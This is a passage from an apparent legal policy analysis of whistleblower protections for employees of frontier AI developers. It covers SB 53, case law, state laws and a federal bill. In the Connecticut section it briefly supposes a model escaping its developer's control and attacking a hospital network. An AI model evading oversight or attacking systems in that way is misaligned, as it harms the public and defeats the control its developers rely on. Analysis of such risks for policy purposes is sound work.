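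OpenAI gave up much of this power in June 2024. The company said it would no longer exclude former employees who worked for competitors from tender offers and would not force anyone to sell their equity back at fair market value, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2024). Current employees would still take priority if staff wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that looser rules applied to a sale that December. In the more recent sale at the $852 billion valuation, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

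Vesting rules affect how much a worried employee loses by resigning early. OpenAI used to require employees to work for six months before any equity vested, but dropped this condition in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Under the old rule, a new evaluator who discovered a serious problem in the fourth month would have had a strong reason to say nothing until the seventh.

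Shares can discourage criticism even if the company makes no threat. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the lock-up period after a public listing had ended. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that the shares made up a huge proportion of his net worth. Within a day of announcing his departure, Ho wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued, which could only lower the value of his own shares. His case shows that some people will speak anyway, though he was criticizing the companies' finances, not revealing a danger.

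A listing reduces the company's leverage over employees, but not immediately. On 20 November 2026, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading, insiders had billions of shares they could not yet sell, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Once this lock-up ends, employees can sell without the company's help, and those who become rich can more easily afford to lose their jobs. Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that the listing would make many of them millionaires, if not billionaires.

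Employees of a listed company can still lose their unvested shares if it fires them, and whether a court can restore those shares depends on the remedies available for retaliation. Insider-trading law also generally prevents employees who know about a serious undisclosed incident from selling their shares until it becomes public, if the news would matter to investors. Until then, their savings depend on the company they are thinking of reporting.

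## Proving retaliation and what a worker can recover

A company that fires an employee who has made a report will rarely admit that the report was the reason. It will cite missed deadlines, a leak or a colleague's complaint, and sometimes that will be the real reason. SB 53 deals with such disputes mainly by setting out what each side must prove and to what standard.

### Two burdens of proof

Under section 1107.1(g), which Counsel Stack reproduces, the employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that retaliation for the report was a "contributing factor" in what the company did to them. A contributing factor need not be the main reason.

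If the employee succeeds, the company must show that it had proper reasons, unrelated to the report, and that these would have led it to do the same thing anyway. It has to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". California courts take this to mean that the company's claim must be highly probable, but they don't set a percentage.

Suppose an evaluator reports a dangerous test result to the Attorney General in March, and the company lays off the evaluator and 30 other people in April. The evaluator had missed two deadlines, but the manager had written to a colleague that nobody who had gone to the state could work on the next launch. A jury could easily find that the report contributed to the decision, even if the layoffs were genuine. The company would then have to prove it highly probable that it would have chosen the evaluator anyway. If the jurors thought this only 60 percent likely,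 the evaluator should win, though the company would have won under a preponderance standard.

The wording comes almost unchanged from section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which has governed claims under section 1102.5 for two decades. Some courts still used a stricter test from discrimination law until Justice Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) rejected it. Wallen Lawson, who is unconnected to the Fidelity case, looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He alleged that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually ended the practice but kept Lawson under the same supervisor, and fired Lawson some months later. It had a plausible reason, since he had often missed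 his sales targets.

The trial judge ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to. An employer can have both a genuine reason and a retaliatory one, and the employee meets the first burden by proving that the retaliatory one contributed to its decision. PPG objected that too many meritless claims would go to trial. Kruger answered that employers can still raise their defense before trial, and that complaints about how little employees must prove should go to the Legislature.

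### Intent and knowledge

Sarbanes-Oxley has a nearly identical rule, which the US Supreme Court interpreted in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank's clients, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew it. UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jurors had not been asked whether UBS acted with retaliatory intent. All nine justices held that Murray did not have to prove such intent. It is enough that the employer treated a worker worse because of the report, even without ill will.

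The California court had written in the *PPG* case that liability requires retaliatory intent. This may conflict with *Murray* less than it appears to, because the *PPG* opinion requires only that one of the employer's reasons be retaliatory. Under *Murray*, a manager who moves an evaluator to a lesser job out of sincere concern that the report has left them exhausted cannot use that concern as a defense. A developer in California could still try that defense, although *Murray* now gives the employee a good answer.

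A verdict can also depend on the jury instructions. When *Murray* went back to the appeals court, the court threw out the verdict again in 2025, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The *PPG* opinion quotes very similar language with approval, so California's test may be easier for employees to meet.

The people who made the decision must also have known or suspected that the employee had reported something. The better a channel hides anonymous reporters, the harder it is for them to prove that the company punished them for using it. Section 1102.5 helps by forbidding retaliation against someone the employer *believes* has made a report or may make one. SB 53's chapter forbids retaliation only "for disclosing". If two evaluators saw a test result and the company fires one for a report the other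 made, the fired evaluator has a clear claim only if the report concerned a violation of law.

### The 90-day presumption

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) made the first step in proving retaliation easier for many workers. If an employer takes a prohibited action within 90 days of an employee's protected activity, the law creates a presumption in favor of the employee's claim, which the employer can rebut with evidence.

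It is doubtful whether this presumption covers every SB 53 claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) ties it to two provisions, section 98.6 of the Labor Code and the Equal Pay Act, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 has its own. Section 98.6 protects conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the code. Section 1102.5 is in Chapter 5, so an employee who reports a violation can add a claim under section 98.6 and use the presumption. But the Legislature put SB 53's whistleblower provisions in a new Chapter 5.1, so an employee whose claim rests only on those provisions may not be able to do the same.

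An evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law would have to rely on a catch-all in section 98.6, which forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them". The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally supports applying the catch-all to such a report. A developer would reply that SB 53's drafters copied the burdens of proof in full and could have copied the presumption of retaliation too. The evaluator should still plead the presumption, but needs enough evidence to win without it.

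### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI, in April 2024. He gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written an internal memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and human resources gave him a warning. OpenAI later accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a document on preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that such sharing was normal. He also said the company told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him.

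An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

No court has tested either account. If a jury believed that OpenAI made the remark about the memo, Aschenbrenner would meet the first burden easily, and the company would struggle to prove that it would have fired him for the leak alone. If the jury did not believe him, the case would depend on how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar documents.

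He would first have needed a protected disclosure, though, and in 2024 weak security was not in itself a violation. Today a large frontier developer must follow the cybersecurity practices in its published framework, so a memo showing that it had failed to follow them could qualify. The law would still not protect sending the document to outside researchers. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for action against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, which SB 53's chapter lacks.

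The second dismissal came in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

In California, she would have to show only that her objections contributed to her firing, and the timing would help. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that almost nobody could prove that her firing was retaliation. A jury would want to know who complained about her and when, whether the investigator knew of her objections, and what the company had done to other managers after similar findings. Because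 an employer has a duty to act on discrimination, solid answers from OpenAI could well be enough for it to win.

Whether the law protected what she said is harder to decide. SB 53 was in force, but harm to children from a chatbot rarely fits its definition of a catastrophic risk. She would probably need reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break another law, such as a consumer protection law.

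### The first lawsuits

No suit under SB 53's whistleblower chapter appears to have become public. The nearest case is former engineer Devin Kim's suit against xAI, described in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI fired Kim on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed the act, so he is suing under Labor Code sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and the judge-made rule against firing workers in violation of public policy.

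*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) gives Kim's version of events. Kim says he warned in January and July 2025 that the Grok models could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He moved to the safety team full-time in July and wrote a report in August finding that Grok discriminated against some racial groups. On Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk on the project. The following Monday, days before a planned demonstration, his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him that it was "not working out" and fired him. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, allegedly objected and later told Kim that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing.

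These are one side's allegations. xAI and SpaceX had not commented by 11 June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). If the allegations are accurate, the three-day gap and the shifting explanations are the kind of evidence that shows a contributing factor. The 90-day presumption would also apply, provided Kim's reports concerned violations of law.

That condition is the weak point in Kim's case. To meet it, the complaint cites a federal statute on teaching people to make weapons, a California provision on the state's AI policy and several consumer-protection rules. SB 53 would have removed some of this difficulty, because Kim collected data on biological risks for the safety team, which would very likely have made him a covered employee. But it would have covered only his warnings about weapons, not his findings about racial bias, and the complaint links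 the timing of his dismissal mostly to the bias project. He would have had to prove that the earlier warnings also contributed to his dismissal.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, has filed a second suit. DigiconAsia reports that he is also suing under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and accuses the company of putting rapid commercialization ahead of safeguards. Figure has said publicly that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. As in the *PPG* case, a jury could accept that his performance was poor and still find that his complaints contributed to the dismissal.

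### Keeping the job while the case continues

A trial can take years, so the most valuable remedy for many employees is an early injunction, which could require the company to keep them on or take them back while the case is pending. SB 53 makes this unusually easy to obtain. Courts normally expect an applicant to show that they will probably win, but under SB 53 appropriate relief "shall be issued" once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether refusing the order would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. The order stays in force during an appeal.

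The employee keeps earning a salary, and probably keeps vesting shares and holding any visa that depends on the job. The company can still discipline or dismiss them for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. SB 53 does not specify what work the company must give them, so a developer might offer to pay an evaluator to stay at home without access to its models. This would protect the evaluator's income but take away the work that lets them notice the next problem. A judge worried that other employees will stay silent would have some reason to reject the offer.

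### Damages, reinstatement and lawyers' fees

Under SB 53, a court can order the company to pay the reasonable attorney's fees of an employee who wins. Few people who have lost their salary could otherwise fund years of litigation against an AI developer. The act does not mention back pay, reinstatement or damages. Luskin considers this a serious flaw that will cause further litigation, and doubts whether employees can still use the judge-made rule against wrongful discharge.

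It is fairly clear that a dismissed employee can add a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, because a closing section of the act states that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". Through that claim, the employee can seek lost earnings, compensation for emotional distress and, in cases of malice, oppression or fraud, punitive damages. The employee, rather than the employer, must prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

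Her first concern is stronger, because most of the older statutory remedies belong to sections in Chapter 5 or to section 98.6. Even section 1105, which Kruger cites for an employee's right to sue for damages, refers to violations of "this chapter". A court would probably still allow damages under SB 53, because it would be strange for the Legislature to write detailed burdens of proof for a lawsuit in which the employee could win only legal fees.

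| Rule | Employee reported a violation of law | Covered employee reported a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Two burdens of proof | Yes | Yes |
| Early injunction and attorney's fees | Yes | Yes |
| 90-day presumption | Yes, through section 98.6 | Doubtful |
| Statutory right to reinstatement and lost pay | Yes, through section 98.6 | Doubtful, though a court might order both |
| Civil penalty of up to $10,000 for the employee | Yes | Doubtful |
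| Ban on punishing someone wrongly suspected of reporting | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Ban on punishing a whistleblower's relative | Yes | Not mentioned |

An employee who reports a danger therefore has another reason to include any violation they reasonably suspect. The last row matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

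SB 53 sets no deadline for suing. Employees in California generally have three years to sue on a claim created by statute and two to sue for wrongful discharge, but only one to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Commissioner. Many employees will also have signed arbitration agreements, and Luskin notes that SB 53 does not void them. California could have done little about these agreements, because federal law generally prevents states from banning them.

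### Ten thousand dollars or a million

California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, an amount the Institute for Law & AI calls "meagre". Since Senate Bill 497, the money has gone to the employee. The Legislature wrote the penalty for violations of sections 1102.5 and 98.6, so a developer that punishes someone for reporting a danger that breaks no law may not owe it. The Institute, however, assumes that the penalty applies throughout SB 53.

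California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer that breaches its transparency duties, but it does not cover retaliation. The maximum fine for hiding a critical safety incident is 100 times the maximum for firing the engineer who reported it.

The ratio is hard to defend, but raising the smaller figure to $1 million would not deter the largest companies much. At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $10,000 in about seven seconds and $1 million in about eleven minutes. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that private lawsuits might deter retaliation instead. How much those lawsuits cost a company depends largely on whether courts include equity in damages.

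### What one year's pay is worth

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. They use these figures to examine the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would award double back pay. The table shows that award, before interest, for an engineer who loses one year's pay.

| | Equity is 44% of pay | Equity is 57% of pay |
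|---|---|---|
| Cash pay | $311,920 | $239,510 |
| Equity | $245,080 | $317,490 |
| Double back pay, excluding equity | $623,840 | $479,020 |
| Double back pay, including equity | $1,114,000 | $1,114,000 |

Excluding equity roughly halves the award. The doubling partly obscures this, since even the lower award is most of one year's total pay. SB 53 has no doubling, so a California court that left out equity would award only the cash, leaving the engineer $245,080 to $317,490 short for each year.

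The true loss may be larger, because companies often grant shares that vest over four years. If the company fired this engineer after one year, the remaining shares would have been worth about $735,000 to $950,000 at the original price, and perhaps several times that if the company had grown. The loss may also be smaller, because courts subtract what an employee earns, or could reasonably have earned, in a comparable new job. An engineer hired by a competitor within three months might lose little salary but still lose shares granted at a low price.

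California law is unsettled on whether an employee can recover those shares. In *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), an employee of a mobile-games company sued over stock options he lost when the company dismissed him. The California Court of Appeal held that stock options are not "wages" under the Labor Code. A developer would cite this holding against any claim for lost wages that included equity.

The ruling concerned options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, whereas many AI employees receive shares once they vest. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court treated restricted stock as a form of wages, though one that employees earn only when it vests. Section 98.6 also covers lost "work benefits", which could include equity even if "wages" does not. Damages for wrongful discharge or breach of contract are not confined to wages either. Kim has also brought a contract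 claim, alleging that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

Even where the law allows recovery for unvested shares, the employee has to prove how much they were worth. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have called such damages speculative, and shares in a private company have no daily market price. The company may also argue that the employee would have left before the shares vested. Claims for vested shares are easier, because a company that cancels them has taken something identifiable.

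## Other state laws and the bills in Congress

SB 53 protects only people whose employment falls under California law, so an evaluator in Chicago or New York has to rely on other laws. Illinois and Connecticut both passed whistleblower provisions for frontier developers in 2026, copying much of California's text. New York already had a general whistleblower law that covers many of the same reports. A bill in Congress would protect AI workers in every state.

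### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section repeats most of California's SB 53 word for word. It keeps the limit to covered employees, the reasonable cause test and the catastrophic threshold. Large frontier developers must run the same anonymous channel, with monthly updates. California has required such a channel since January 2026, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois channel as going beyond California's approach.

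Some of Illinois's changes help employees. Illinois lists its emergency management agency among the recipients of protected reports, whereas California left out its Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, so an employee can report a missed deadline much sooner than under California's 15-day rule. Large frontier developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, and the agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so employees of a listed company will know that the law applies to it.

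Other changes are less helpful. The definition of a critical safety incident refers only to frontier models, so someone who tests a developer's smaller models may not be a covered employee. The exemption meant to protect employees' reports from public-records requests refers to reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20, and section 30 concerns the act's relationship to other laws. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a company seeking a copy of a report could argue otherwise.

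The largest difference is in the remedy. SB 315 gives no one the right to sue over a violation, and its civil penalties of up to $3 million do not apply to retaliation. Under section 20 alone, an evaluator fired for going to the Attorney General would have no claim for lost wages.

In Illinois, employees of AI developers can bring a claim under the state's general whistleblower statute, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* rewrote from January 2025. The statute now protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer is violating the law or that its activities pose a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It does not require a minimum number of casualties. An employee may report to a supervisor, an officer, a board member, or a government or law enforcement agency. The statute counts many contract workers as employees.

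Before 2025, the Illinois statute required "reasonable cause to believe", as California's does. The legislature replaced that test with good faith, then returned to the older test when it copied SB 53. A biosecurity evaluator who relies on section 20 therefore needs better grounds for the same warning than a recruiter who relies on the general statute. The evaluator can also use the general statute, because SB 315 does not limit that statute. An evaluator who sincerely trusted a result that a colleague had shown to be a scoring error would have a much better claim in Illinois than in California.

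The general statute also has stronger remedies. An employee who wins can get the job back and receive back pay with 9 percent interest, legal costs, up to $10,000 in additional damages and a further $10,000 civil penalty. Retaliation is also a misdemeanor. The employer can defend itself by showing it acted "solely" for reasons unrelated to the report. That defense fails if the report played any part, whereas in California the company can still win by proving it would have done the same anyway. The statute protects people who refuse an order they believe in good faith to be illegal, while California protects them only if the order was actually illegal.

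SB 315 adds one sentence to this statute, forbidding retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI act. Unlike the older provisions, the sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who told a journalist that a developer had hidden an incident. SB 53 would not protect that engineer. However, the sentence refers to a violation rather than a belief that one occurred, so a developer could argue that the engineer is protected only if a violation actually occurred. The sentence also does not say that the violator must be the employer, so it could help the staff of the outside auditors whom large developers must hire from 2028, at least if their own firm punished them for reporting a developer.

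Few employees of frontier AI developers can use these protections yet. Illinois's general whistleblower statute applies to employers with at least one employee in the state, but courts usually assume that a state's employment laws protect only people who work there. Google and Meta have offices in Chicago, but most of the industry's safety staff work in California, New York or London.

### Connecticut

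Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's law on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), and its frontier provisions took effect on 1 October. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* notes that the frontier provisions consist only of whistleblower protections and require no public disclosures from developers. State law therefore sets no safety framework or incident deadline whose breach an employee in Connecticut could report.

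The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) includes expert-level help with weapons, and crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without human oversight, but leaves out a model's evasion of its developer's control. The act still covers employees who manage the risk of losing control of a model. Someone with that job could report that an escaped model might attack a hospital network, because that would be a cyberattack, but could not report the danger of escape by itself.

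Connecticut's ban on retaliation has a more basic fault. It forbids a developer to adopt a rule, policy or contract *providing that* a manager "may discipline or retaliate against" a covered employee who reports a danger, but it does not expressly forbid the retaliation itself. Hardly any company would write such a policy, and a company without one could fire an employee for reporting a danger and argue that it had complied. SB 53 avoids this problem by forbidding retaliation separately from rules or contracts that prevent a report. Davis Polk reads Connecticut's law as an ordinary ban on retaliation, which is surely what the legislature intended, but a court would have to go beyond the literal wording to agree.

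In the same sentence, California's list of people who can receive reports seems to have become a list of people who might retaliate. The sentence mentions managers and colleagues with authority to investigate, but no outside body to which an employee may report a danger.

The law also does not let the employee sue. The Attorney General can sue for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, a tenth of California's. The general whistleblower statute, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023), does let employees sue for reinstatement, lost wages and benefits. But it covers reports to a public body about suspected violations of law, not about dangers, and employees have 90 days to sue. Connecticut courts also require the employee to show that the company's stated reason for its action is a pretext, the test the California Supreme Court rejected in the *PPG*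 case.

An employee fired for reporting a danger that breaks no law might have a stronger claim under another Connecticut statute, section 31-51q, which forbids employers to punish employees for constitutionally protected speech that does not substantially interfere with their work. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the statute can protect what private employees say as part of their jobs about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety.

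Connecticut's law improves on California's SB 53 in one respect. It prohibits a company from sharing an anonymous report with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, whereas SB 53 only removes the duty to share the report with that person.

### New York, Colorado and Utah

New York's law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. An early version of the bill protected employees, but the Legislature removed those provisions before passing it in 2025, most likely because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protected every private-sector employee who reports a violation or a substantial and specific danger, and a section copied from California's law would have been narrower and covered fewer people.

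The RAISE Act still widens the protection under section 740, because employees will also be able to report violations of the Act's transparency and reporting duties. A recruiter in Manhattan who reasonably believes that a developer has concealed an incident, for example, will be able to report it under that section.

That section also protects reports to more recipients than SB 53 does, including Congress, state legislatures, courts and law enforcement agencies. But an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, and a supervisor who the employee reasonably believes already knows and will not act. An evaluator who wants to report directly to the state should record why an exception applies. An employee who wins can recover the job, lost pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to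 $10,000, with punitive damages if the retaliation was willful or malicious.

New York relies on its general whistleblower law, Section 740, so developers there have no state duty to run an anonymous reporting channel like the one SB 53 requires. Section 740 does require every employer to post a notice of employees' rights under it. That notice matters because the RAISE Act itself contains no whistleblower protection.

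Bills in two other states failed. Colorado's House Bill 25-1212 would have protected workers at developers of foundation models who reported a risk to public safety, even if the developer had broken no law. It died in committee in 2025. Utah's House Bill 286 combined whistleblower protections with a duty to publish safety and child-protection plans. The White House told Utah's lawmakers in February 2026 that it opposed the bill, and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

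### The federal bill, clause by clause

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. He said that too many people working in AI felt unable to speak up, according to Capitol Releases. The bill differs from SB 53 in nearly every clause.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whom it calls "covered individuals". It sets no computing or revenue threshold, and it defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays a person for work. It would therefore protect a nurse who reported that a hospital's diagnostic system was breaking federal law. Because the definition depends on payment, an unpaid outside evaluator could not use the bill against a developer.

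Workers may report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is any lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about security at OpenAI would have fit the first category, and he would not have needed to identify a violation of law or estimate casualties.

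The second category omits state law. Gitau and colleagues note that an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have no federal protection for that report, even though most American rules on frontier AI are state rules. They want Congress to add state AI laws to the category. A breach of SB 53 might still qualify if it was also a failure to deal with a danger, but publishing a transparency report late would rarely be such a failure.

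*How sure they must be.* A reasonable belief is enough, as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member or committee of Congress. SB 53 leaves doubt about whether reports to Congress are protected. The bill also protects reports to supervisors and to anyone else at the company who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state regulators, but the bill may already cover them because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", while Sarbanes-Oxley specifies a "federal" one. The bill does not protect reports to the press. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

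To enforce these protections, a worker first complains to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to the worker's bad faith, the worker can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill borrows the department's procedure from the whistleblower law for airline workers, including its burdens of proof, which are the same as California's. That law gives workers only 90 days to complain. The bill lets workers sue years after the retaliation, but only if they have first complained to the department. A fired evaluator who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose the right to sue, unless a court decided that the 90-day deadline did not apply. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer deadline into the bill, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley.

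Although the bill's text does not mention it, the borrowed procedure also requires the department to order preliminary relief if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. That relief can include reinstatement, and the employer's objections do not suspend a reinstatement order. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to provide for an injunction at that stage. An explicit power for courts to grant one would still help, because a worker may wait months for the department's findings.

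Under the bill, a worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The company pays no separate fine. Gitau and colleagues propose one of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation. At Anthropic's revenue rate in May 2026, that would be up to about $470 million for firing one person. Such a fine would deter retaliation, but it is so far above anything in comparable laws that it could lose the bill votes.

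Under the bill, no agreement can waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration before seeking relief, a protection that California could not effectively have provided. But the bill does not forbid companies from writing intimidating confidentiality agreements. Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

The table compares the American texts for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

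| Text | Who may report | Belief required | Danger required | Recipients outside the company | Employee's main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered employees | Reasonable cause | Catastrophic | Attorney General, federal authorities | Lawsuit, early injunction, legal fees |
| Illinois SB 315, section 20 | Covered employees | Reasonable cause | Catastrophic | Attorney General, emergency agency, federal authorities | None in the section itself |
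| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees and some contractors | Good faith | Substantial and specific | Government and law enforcement agencies | Lawsuit for job, back pay and up to $20,000 more |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | Covered employees | Reasonable cause | Catastrophic, without loss of control as such | None named | None in the law; the state may sue |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific | Public bodies, including Congress, usually after telling the employer | Lawsuit for job, lost pay and up to $10,000 more; sometimes punitive damages |
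| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees, contractors and former workers of both kinds | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific, plus a failure to respond appropriately | Attorney General, agencies, Congress | Labor complaint, then lawsuit; job and double back pay |

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects a federal employee who reveals a substantial and specific danger, but the danger provision in the federal AI bill protects a worker who reveals a "failure to appropriately respond" to one. Gitau and colleagues call that phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it.

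Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives novices expert-level help with a pathogen. The company adds a filter that blocks most dangerous requests, but the evaluator believes a determined user could get around it in an afternoon and writes to a senator. The company then fires the evaluator. Under the federal employees' test, a court would ask whether the evaluator could reasonably have believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Under the bill, it would also ask whether the evaluator could reasonably have believed the filter was inadequate.

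Gitau and colleagues call this a double burden of proof. They add that the bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle the meaning, and that a company could cite any measure, however cosmetic, in its defense. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate, not proof. But the worker must still defend two judgments instead of one, and the company knows far more about its response than most of its employees do.

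The phrase could cause even more trouble for early warnings. The first person to notice a danger usually tells a manager before the company has had a chance to respond. If the manager fires them immediately, the company can argue that the employee reported a danger but not a failure to deal with it. If a court agreed, the bill would protect a second warning better than the first, even though the first is more useful.

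The bill may use this wording because it is defining a *violation*, and a danger is not in itself something a company has done wrong. The phrase also excludes complaints about dangers that the company has already dealt with. But courts could exclude those without it, because a danger that the company has fixed is no longer substantial.

### The bills' progress in Congress

The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day he introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026.

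That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They write that the amendment extends the protections to contractors, but Grassley's original text already included independent contractors, so the change may be smaller than they suggest.

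The chance was still slim. Senators file hundreds of amendments to the defense bill in a typical year and vote on few of them, and negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber adopts when they write the final text. On 1 July, the House was about to vote on its version and the Senate had not scheduled a debate, according to the Association of Old Crows' *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues were still suggesting improvements to the protections on 20 August. If the current Congress does not enact the protections before it ends on 3 January 2027, Grassley's bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

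A separate proposal for the House's defense bill would set up a program for reporting AI incidents within the Department of Defense. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) reports that the proposal includes protected disclosures but leaves the details vague. It would not replace Grassley's bill because it concerns the department's own use of AI.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues praise them more cautiously than Grassley's. But the draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

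### What preemption would change

Grassley's bill has no clause preempting (overriding) state law, so it would set a national minimum. If it passed, a covered employee in San Francisco could use SB 53, the federal law or both.

The effect of a preemption clause on whistleblowers depends on its wording. In May 2025, the House passed one that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. It exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like comparable technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

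Similar wording would almost certainly suspend SB 53's transparency duties, but it is unclear whether the whistleblower chapter would survive. California could argue that it should, because it regulates how employers treat their staff rather than how they build models. A developer would answer that the chapter applies only to AI companies and that the protected reports concern their models.

Even if the chapter survived, employees would lose much of its benefit. A developer's lawyers would argue that it can't violate a duty the state is unable to enforce, and employees who reported that the developer had broken its safety framework would have to litigate the point. Section 1102.5 is a general law and would probably remain in force, but it would have the same problem, because it protects reports of violations and the violations most relevant to AI safety are violations of SB 53.

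Preemption would cost employees in Illinois and New York less protection. Those states' general whistleblower statutes protect reports of dangers without mentioning AI, so a clause aimed at AI laws would probably leave them in force. Preemption would therefore do the most harm in California, where far more frontier AI employees work. If the clause also removed California's whistleblower chapter, an engineer there who reported a danger that broke no law would have only the protections available in 2024.

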